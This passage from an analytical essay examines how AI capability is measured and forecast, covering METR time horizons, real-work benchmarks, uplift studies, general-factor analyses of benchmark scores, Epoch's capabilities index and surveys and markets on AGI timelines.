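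Project length explains only a little of GPT-5.2's low score on the Remote Labor Index. The model's logistic curve, with a 50% horizon of 6.6 hours and a slope of 0.6, predicts a success rate of about 38% on software tasks that take 11.5 hours. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the index's freelance projects, half of which were shorter than 11.5 hours.

Most of the gap must come from the kind of work. Many freelance projects involve video, sound or 3D models, and a system has to inspect its own results in programs designed for people. METR's tasks suit a model that mainly reads and writes text. The Center for AI Safety also found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. A time horizon calculated from such projects would therefore mean very little. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe music that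 a skilled professional could write down quickly.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. It found similar growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons to vary over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The description "a model with a 10-hour horizon" is therefore incomplete without "on METR's software tasks."

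Within software, too, results depend on how testers grade the work. In a small 2025 study, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real jobs from open-source projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready for the projects to accept. The model often left out documentation or tests, or wrote code that would be hard to maintain. Automatic tests that check whether a program runs correctly can't detect most of these faults.

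All three evaluations supply more context than many jobs do. GDPval tasks come with the relevant files, freelance projects come with a client's brief, and METR designs its tasks for someone who has never seen the project. METR compares its contractors to new hires, who would take longer than an employee who already knows the code. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened the GDPval requests so that the model had to work out more of the context. Much of an employee's value may lie in knowing which file is out of date or what the boss meant, and complete instructions remove the need for that knowledge.

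### Checking the measurements

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Many AI tests do badly by this standard. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half aimed to measure something with a vague or disputed definition, such as reasoning. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Without these, readers can mistake a lucky result for progress.

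Tests built from real work avoid some of the trouble with definitions, since a finished floor plan is easier to define than "reasoning". They still need statistics. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index by only five projects out of 240, which could easily be chance. The rise from 6 projects to 99 is too large to be chance, although better harnesses and larger budgets may account for part of it.

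The time horizon also depends on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 26 models. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30.

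Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 30-minute horizon to a 5-hour one is a much bigger improvement than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages the times. A task that half the people fail is harder than the successful times suggest, and counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. METR suspects an error in the opposite direction, because an expert who knew the project would finish sooner than METR's contractors did. ErnestScribbler calculated that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between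 people could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The growth rate was much less sensitive. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. An error that affects only the longest tasks would not cancel out, and METR knows least about those tasks.

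### Effects on people at work

Even a valid test of a model's work may be a poor guide to how much the model helps people. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They expected AI to shorten the work by 24%. Afterwards they thought AI had shortened it by 20%, but the tasks where AI was allowed had taken 19% longer.

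These developers knew their projects unusually well and needed little help from a model new to the code, so the study is weaker evidence about beginners or people working on unfamiliar code. The models, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are also long out of date. The experiment is still a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of how much time AI saves them.

METR ran the study again with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. The true benefit was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some jobs out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI, and these were probably the jobs where AI would have saved the most time. METR announced that it would change the study's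 design.

One solution is to let everybody use AI and vary the model. In a pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed almost four times as many projects as Opus 4.6. Both results favor the newer model, but nobody could have calculated one from the other. The pilot covered only one task, so the effect on other research could be larger or smaller.

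Records from inside AI companies are less flattering. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons from benchmarks with OpenAI and Google data on how well AI does their employees' work. He estimated from benchmark scores that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which implies about 9 minutes. When he compared the same models on benchmarks and company data, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

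Naam's test-based horizons are themselves estimates, because he converted them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. He also discusses the objection that some requests at work are impossible, which can greatly lower an 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of requests, whatever their length, are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the system with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has to succeed at about 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon falls from 2 hours to about 24 minutes, although it is just as capable as before.

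So impossible requests could explain a fivefold gap, but a 33-fold or 41-fold gap would also need other causes, such as missing context or stricter judges. Naam is probably right that test-based horizons greatly overstate how reliably AI handles everyday requests. His figures are weaker evidence that the models lack the abilities METR measured, because the two sets of requests are very different.

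A smaller trial supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research organization, gave six models tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the top two models on Epoch's own capabilities index.

### From a task to a job

A good score on a set of tasks is evidence that the same system, with a similar harness and budget, will succeed about as often on similar tasks with similar instructions. This may be enough for a company that buys a lot of such tasks. A company that wants to replace an employee also needs to know who will decide what to do, notice when the plan has changed and deal with the customers. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents.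 Brand and Burnham expect systems with better scores to be more useful, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can do a whole job.

Somebody also has to check the AI's work. Suppose a project takes a person 10 hours, checking the AI's version takes 1 hour, and a failed version is useless. With a success rate of 2.5%, trying the AI first takes 10.75 hours on average, which is longer than doing the project without it. With a rate of 41.3%, it takes about 6.9 hours. But if checking takes 5 hours, using even the better system takes almost 11 hours on average. Whether a system is worth using therefore depends on how easily someone can recognize a bad result, as well as on its score.

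METR's November update included some work that is difficult to check automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mythos 5 had shown a similar weakness in June, when it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. An employee who designs research has to make such choices before they can give anyone a well-defined task.

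A broader sample of tasks would help with part of the problem. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used the American government's descriptions of occupations to assemble more than 6,000 tasks, and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of them. But they included only tasks that involve text and that a language model could plausibly help with. An employer whose work falls outside that sample still has to guess from results on other tasks, and the accuracy of that guess depends on whether models that improve at one kind of work tend to improve at others.

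## Whether abilities rise together

An employer who uses someone's performance at one kind of work to predict their performance at another relies on a pattern well known to psychologists. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on tests of memory, arithmetic and spatial reasoning. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability explained this. If AI models follow the same pattern, supporters of the intelligence framing have a good reply to its critics, because one number would help predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't been tested on.

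AI models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, and this pattern is stronger across models than across people. However, it predicts a model's performance on an untried task less reliably than the headline figures suggest.

### One number from many scores

Suppose testers run many models on three benchmarks, and the scores on each pair of benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in an exact straight-line relationship, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. The *first principal component* is the weighted total of the three scores that captures as much as possible of the differences among the models. When all the tests correlate positively, this total is a common way to measure a *general factor*, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores.

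To work out how much it captures, the statistician rescales each benchmark so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. The three benchmarks then have a total variance of 3. If every correlation equals r, the best total weights the benchmarks equally and has a variance of 1 + 2r, so:

share of variance = (1 + 2r) / 3

With r at 0.8, the share is 2.6/3, or 87%. If the testers compare only similar models and the correlations fall to 0.3, the share falls to 1.6/3, or 53%.

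For three benchmarks with correlations of 0.3, even the first component's 53% share of the variance overstates the strength of the general factor, because three completely uncorrelated benchmarks would still give a share of one third. With 30 benchmarks, correlations of 0.3 would give a share of only 32%. The square of the correlation gives the proportion of variation in one benchmark that another accounts for, which is 64% at a correlation of 0.8 but only 9% at 0.3. So when correlations among three benchmarks fall from 0.8 to 0.3, the first component's share drops by less than half, while most of the power to predict one benchmark from another disappears.

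### Three factors or one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29 models, including versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors described the scores better than one: reasoning, comprehension, and language modeling (the basic skill of predicting the next word). Together they accounted for 82% of the variance. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so improving one ability may weaken another. With so few models, the statistical fit was poor, but a second method better suited to small samples produced similar groups of tasks.

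A much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), found one dominant factor. It started with 3,862 models from a public website and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. On 12 tests, the average correlation was 0.73 and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, the usual figures are 0.45 to 0.50 and 40% to 50%. Part of the difference may come from better measurement, because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. The tests were also rather similar. None involved spatial reasoning, and scores on the European history and American history exams had a correlation of 0.97.

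The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between these two results to studies that do not meet the conditions for this kind of analysis. One condition is a set of tests broad enough to cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may need a different one.

Neither study tried to predict results on a new task. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a way to do that, called observational scaling laws. They reduced a model's benchmark scores to a few principal components and used those to predict how it would do on another task. Ordinary scaling laws start from the model's size, data and computing power instead.

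In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tested this method on 19 reasoning tasks, holding out one at a time. Kearns estimated the components from the other 18 tasks, used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out task to estimate its relationship to the components, and then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.47, against 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. Kearns's own method, which combines size with several distinct abilities, reduced the error to 1.16, but the improvement over 1.47 was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

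The averages hide large differences between tasks. The component method's error was about 0.1 on a test of logical deduction and 5.5 on a puzzle about who is lying. The method's data also included most models' results on the held-out tasks, so those tasks were not really new to it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A simple average would be unfair, because most models have taken only some of the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by adapting a technique that educators use to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so that these come as close as possible to the known scores:

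expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how fast the score rises from there. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
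| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. When the index came out, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

One number summarizes the scores surprisingly well. Ho and his co-authors had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. But the researchers had fitted the formula to these same scores, so the percentages measure how well it summarizes those scores, not how well it predicts new ones.

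In a tougher check, Ho and colleagues related capability to METR's time horizons in about 60% of the models that had both, and used the rest for validation. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Individual benchmarks typically accounted for 62%, so combining them helped. Such results are easier to get when release dates vary widely because, as Epoch AI points out, models released far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Across Epoch AI's collection, the median correlation between the rankings on two benchmarks was 0.79 if they were in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 if they were not.

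Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after the general factor. Greg Burnham, who wrote it, used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled the gaps with estimates from similar models. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, which, with dozens of benchmarks, would correspond to an average correlation of roughly 0.5. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce, but it could be interpreted. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's recognized the pattern as Claude. The five highest models all came from Anthropic and the five lowest from OpenAI.

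That profile has not lasted, since nobody would call weakness in mathematics typical of Claude after Claude Fable 5.2's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. A second component can therefore describe one company's priorities in one period.

Epoch also publishes scores for particular fields. A model with a math score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on math benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160, and less well elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks for cybersecurity because the general index contained almost none. An official who used the general score to judge cyberattack risk would therefore be assuming that hacking follows the same pattern as mathematics and programming.

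### When the models are alike

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. In the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. It still accounted for 77% after he removed the effect of release date, so improvement over time does not fully explain why abilities rise together. The general factor looks weaker among recent models, however. Frontier companies release models that are close in ability, and buyers and officials most need to tell these models apart.

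Krakauer then divided the models by period and used four benchmarks. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the average correlation was 0.90 and the first component explained 92% of the variance. Among four models from September 2024 onward, the average correlation was 0.43 and the first component explained 64%. He suggests that models trained to reason at length had begun to separate from the rest.

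Four models are far too few to establish this, as he acknowledges. Noise might also explain the result. By late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks. When every model scores about 90%, the small differences that remain may be mostly noise, which lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities still rise together.

Krakauer also subtracted the general component and looked at the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he interprets this as specialization hidden beneath the general factor. But with five equally weighted benchmarks, the subtraction itself produces an average near −0.25 whatever the models are like, because a score above a model's overall level on one benchmark has to be offset by scores below it on others. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated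 with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlated with writing code, so there were probably at least two groups of related skills.

### What a general score leaves out

Epoch calculates a model's expected score on a benchmark from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. It estimates the difficulty and slope from the results of models that have taken the benchmark, so a task's difficulty is unknown if no model has attempted it. An official facing such a task can reasonably expect the model with the higher ECI to do better, but cannot tell whether it will score 5% or 95%.

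Evaluators can estimate a question's difficulty from the question itself, without having seen other systems attempt it. In 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced a method for this called ADeLe, in which an AI model rates how much each benchmark question demands of various abilities, using written descriptions of each level. Evaluators can then compare those demands with what a system has managed before.

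*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a high jumper. If we know she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three. We can't predict much from her having cleared 85% of her past jumps unless we also know how high the bars were.

The researchers started with 18 abilities, such as working memory, planning and understanding other people. They used GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash to rate the demands of more than 19,000 benchmark questions on a scale from 0 to 5. The two models' ratings barely matched on attention or on remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both abilities. They merged the other 16 into eight, because questions that demanded a lot of one ability usually demanded a lot of several. They then estimated six AI systems' levels on each of the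 eight, based on which questions each system got right.

For the other half of the comparison, 410 employees in six kinds of work chose their most important activities. For each activity, they picked the five abilities that a "robot helper" would most need and divided 100 points among them. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of the system's ability scores, weighted by those points.

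The choice of average can change which system scores higher. Suppose a job needs two abilities equally, and one system has levels of 8 and 2 while another has 4 and 4. With an ordinary average, the uneven system scores higher, 5 to 4. If the weaker ability limits the result, the even system scores higher, 4 to 2. Prunty and his co-authors use a geometric average, which multiplies the levels and takes the root, so the two systems tie at 4. No rule is right for every job. Someone with a poor memory can make up for it by planning carefully and taking notes, but a driver with excellent spatial sense still can't drive without learning the controls.

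A single general score would hide the difference between those two systems. But Prunty and colleagues' score only compares systems and activities so that an organization can decide what to try first. It is not a probability of success, so the organization still has to run the trial. The questions also leave out the hardest work, since none reached level 5 on any of the eight abilities and few reached level 4. So profiles handle untried tasks better in principle, but the general score has so far better matched an outside measurement, METR's time horizons.

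### Jagged, but in the same places

*Jaggedness* means great strength on some tasks and weakness on others that people find no harder. It looks like direct evidence against a general factor. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell argues that in people, having one skill often predicts having similar ones, but in AI it does not. Her main example is a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so the answer is 190. All the models in the study did substantially worse when the problems included such details.

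Mitchell also describes systems that got the right answers for the wrong reasons. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended and much worse on later ones, which suggests it had seen the earlier ones. A 2018 program for diagnosing skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler.

These examples are useful as history, but they are poor evidence about current models because GPT-4 and the models in the Apple study are several generations old. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain test, and newer models do research-level mathematics. If Mitchell is right about jaggedness, a model that can do such research might still fail the Apple study's kiwi problem, and only rerunning the study could show whether current models do.

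AI abilities have remained uneven, but the particular weak spots have changed, sometimes within months. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. The later GPT-6 Astra, however, learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than most people needed. Other weaknesses remained in November, including those METR found in judging philosophical arguments and designing AI evaluations.

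None of this contradicts a general factor. A correlation compares models with one another, while jaggedness compares one model's results on different tasks. Imagine three models and a group of people who take two tests:

| | Physics questions | Transcribing music |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 5% |
| Model B | 60% | 10% |
| Model C | 80% | 15% |
| People | 20% | 70% |

Across the three models, scores on the physics and music tests have a correlation of exactly 1, so a single factor accounts for all of the variance. Yet every model is jagged by human standards. The people score below all three models on physics and above all three on music, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests.

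Mitchell is therefore right that our experience of people is a bad guide to AI. We would expect anyone who can answer 80% of the physics questions to manage a simple tune because we are used to people. But she goes too far if she means that one AI skill does not predict another at all, since skills correlate more strongly across models than across people. Prunty and colleagues found that AI systems' performance varied more between abilities than between model families. We would expect this if models from different companies tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses.

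Officials should predict a new model's results on a task from earlier models' results on the same task, rather than from what a person with similar scores could do.

### From a factor to intelligence

Calling the general factor "intelligence" would be a further step. Krakauer separates the statistical fact that scores correlate from the theory that one underlying ability causes the correlation. Psychologists have argued about that theory for a century, and several other explanations would produce the same correlations.

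Model size is an obvious possible explanation for why abilities rise together. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. In the smaller study by Burnell and colleagues, size correlated with all three factors, most strongly with comprehension (0.70). Kearns thinks the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size. When he removed the effect of size, the average correlation between his 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

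But 0.48 is still about as high as the figure for people. In Kearns's own test, the components predicted held-out tasks with less than half the error of size alone, so they must contain information beyond size. And if making a model larger improves it at nearly everything, that is a reason to think size produces a general ability rather than to doubt that one exists.

Overlap between tests could also produce the correlation. Suppose there are ten unrelated skills, and two tests each draw equally on eight of them, with six in common. Scores on the two tests will have a correlation of 6/8, or 0.75, even though no general ability exists. That is close to the average of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found. Prunty and colleagues had difficulty separating their abilities because hard questions tend to need many at once, which suggests that real benchmarks overlap in this way.

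The choice of benchmarks matters for the same reason. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark in two nearly doubles its weight in Epoch's index, even though the models haven't changed. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model can score low despite being very capable in its own field.

Shared training is another possible cause. Most models learn from similar collections of internet text, and their developers try to improve scores on the same well-known tests. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor measures intelligence or only *achievement*, meaning what a model has picked up from training. Chollet makes the same distinction between the ability to learn skills and the skills already learned. Correlations between scores measured after training cannot show which of the two the factor reflects.

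Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks companies' heavy spending on specialized training data is stronger evidence, though it would also make sense if specialized training improved other abilities.

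His proposed test is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure no model has trained on anything like it, and see whether the scores follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

The correlation between abilities is equally useful for predicting next month's model whatever causes it, but the cause matters a great deal to someone who wants to change the pattern. If abilities rise together only because companies pay to improve each of them, a company could stop paying for a dangerous skill and keep improving the rest, but if they rise together because they share a deeper cause, the dangerous skill would improve anyway.

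The general factor gives only indirect support to Krakovna's prediction that planning, scientific research, manipulation and deception will develop together. The benchmarks with the most weight in Burnham's first component cover science questions, programming, mathematics, games and computer-aided design. None of them tests how well a model can manipulate or deceive people. To find out whether those abilities rise with the others, evaluators would have to measure them in many models and add the results to the comparison, as Epoch did for cybersecurity.

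## Forecasting: choosing what to predict

If abilities rise together, next year's models will probably be better at most things. But a forecast also needs an outcome that people will recognize when it happens. "AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040" has one, because it refers to a short list of famous mathematical problems, while "AI will be far more intelligent by 2040" does not. This pushes forecasters toward predicting specific tasks, even when they care about AI in general.

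The mathematical forecast comes from a 2025 survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which a quarter gave it an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) mentions in passing that an OpenAI model solved one of the problems in 2026, the one about the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids. But an expert who expected such a system to be good at research in general might have been surprised by how badly public models did at designing AI evaluations for METR.

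Forecasters therefore face a tradeoff between narrow and broad targets. A forecast with a narrow target is easy to score, but AI may reach the target without the consequences that made people care about it. A broad target, such as AI that can do all human work, matters more, but people may never agree on whether AI has reached it.

### Every task and every occupation

Small changes in the wording of a broad target can move a forecast by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and her co-authors surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the median was 2116.

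The two targets seem nearly identical. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should outperform them in every occupation too. If anything, machines should reach the occupation target first, because some tasks are not part of anyone's job. Each researcher got only one of the two questions, so the gap could arise without any one of them being inconsistent. Still, two groups from the same profession are unlikely to have had such different views of the future.

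*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, suggests that full automation takes longer because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. This explanation is doubtful because the researchers surveyed were told to consider whether machines could do the work and to ignore whether anyone would adopt them. They may simply have pictured different kinds of work, such as writing code when asked about tasks and nursing or plumbing when asked about occupations.

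The way a question is asked can shift the forecast by 10 to 15 years, even when the target stays the same. People tend to give later dates when asked how likely something is by a certain year than when asked for the year in which it becomes 50% likely. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the median in an earlier survey by Grace ranged from the mid-2050s to the late 2060s depending on the framing.

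The 2023 answers are now mainly of historical interest because researchers gave them before AI companies released models trained to reason at length. Opinion was already changing fast. In one year, the median date had moved from 2060 to 2047 for every task and from 2164 to 2116 for every occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey asked about many separate developments as well as AI's overall effect. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This forecast is about AI's effects on society, so 2040 can't be compared directly with 2047 or 2116.

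### The model car

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, has to decide in advance what will settle each question. One of its best-known questions about AGI is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The date will be the one on which developers announce a single system that can do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions meant to expose a machine
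- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, when connected to suitable robot hardware
- average at least 90% on a large collection of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark on the first attempt

The system has to be unified, so a developer can't just bundle four specialist programs together. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction site, repeats the requirement that at least some people can meet each condition.

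In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus was around 2070. By February 2025 it was April 2030, and forecasters put half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. In March 2026 the question was still open, with about 1,800 forecasters and an estimate of September 2032, according to a copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki. The estimated date got later by more than two years during a year of rapid progress in software. One possible reason is that the question also requires a robot.

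People disagree about whether a system that met these conditions would be a general AI. The creator of the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities, might still qualify. The creator will settle the market according to whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. In April 2026 the market gave a 76% chance that the criteria were too weak, but only seven people had traded, so the figure is poor evidence of what forecasters think. Sarma and colleagues also consider the bar lower than many common definitions of AGI. They add that forecasting sites have to narrow a broad idea into something they can check, and that narrower targets are easier to reach, so these sites probably give earlier dates than surveys do.

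Others would call the criteria too strict. Johnson reports for the University of California that four scholars at UC San Diego concluded that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. In an experiment at the same university in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. Those conversations lasted only five minutes, so GPT-4.5 did not come close to meeting the Metaculus condition. But if the scholars are right, neither a longer conversation nor the model car task is necessary to show that a system is AGI.

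Both objections can be correct. One system might pass all four tests but be unable to learn a new job, while another might do nearly all office work but fail because it couldn't assemble the model car. The Metaculus forecast is still a good forecast of when one system will pass these tests. People who quote it as the date of AGI are adding the claim that passing them amounts to AGI, which the forecasters did not have to consider.

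### Extending a trend

METR's time horizon gives forecasters a target with a number attached. Suppose that the best model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and someone wants to know when a model will reach 160 hours, or four working weeks. If the horizon doubles every D months, then:

months needed = D × log<sub>2</sub>(160 / 10) = 4D

At one doubling every 4 months, the four doublings take 16 months. At one every 7 months, they take 28.

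A company might want an 80% chance of success on those 160-hour tasks. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, it now stands at 2 hours. It would then need log<sub>2</sub>(5), or about 2.3, more doublings than the 50% horizon to reach 160 hours.

| Target | One doubling every 4 months | One doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success on 160-hour tasks | 16 months | 28 months |
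| 80% success on 160-hour tasks | 25 months | 44 months |

Forecasts from the same starting point thus differ by more than two years, depending on the growth rate and the standard of success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. Four doublings at that pace would take about 17 months, with a range of 14 to 21. An error in the starting horizon has a smaller effect. ErnestScribbler's analysis allows for a true horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter than the estimate, which would move the date by about 5 months at the faster rate and 8 at the slower one.

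All of these figures assume that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and better than a hyperbolic curve, which rises toward infinity at a definite date. An S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, is harder to rule out because its early part looks exponential. For the same reason, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling, so forecasters can't use the results so far to predict when growth will stop.

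A correct forecast of a 160-hour horizon would also be difficult to confirm, because there might be no suitable test. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. The parts of a long task must depend on one another, as in debugging a complex system where every repair reveals another fault. Such tasks are expensive to create and to time. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that the best models had nearly exhausted even its enlarged collection of tasks.

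### How the trend has held up

Simple extrapolations of METR's early results have mostly been too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In its first paper, METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months recently. The table projects both rates forward from 50 minutes and compares the results with METR's estimates for two later models.

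| Model | Predicted at 7 months per doubling | Predicted at 4 months per doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2.6 hours | 6.0 hours | 12.0 hours |

The four-month rate was closer both times, but it was still too slow. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 included both predictions, so the comparison for that model proves little. If the newest models really have a 50% horizon of a working week, they are also ahead of the four-month rate, which would give about 32 hours in November 2026.

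At least one forecast of a leap above the trend was too bold. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably good arguments that companies might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 by greatly scaling up their training. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress had still sped up, though without a very large jump. He estimated that the doubling time had fallen to about 135 days in 2025, from 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

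Whether forecasters had an acceleration to predict also depended on the measure they chose. Epoch AI found that growth in its general index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that METR's trend sped up by 40% that October, around the time reasoning models appeared. When Epoch AI compared four measures, three showed an acceleration. The exception was WeirdML, a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, where results still fitted a single straight line. Epoch AI suggested that companies' recent training had not focused on working under such tight limits.

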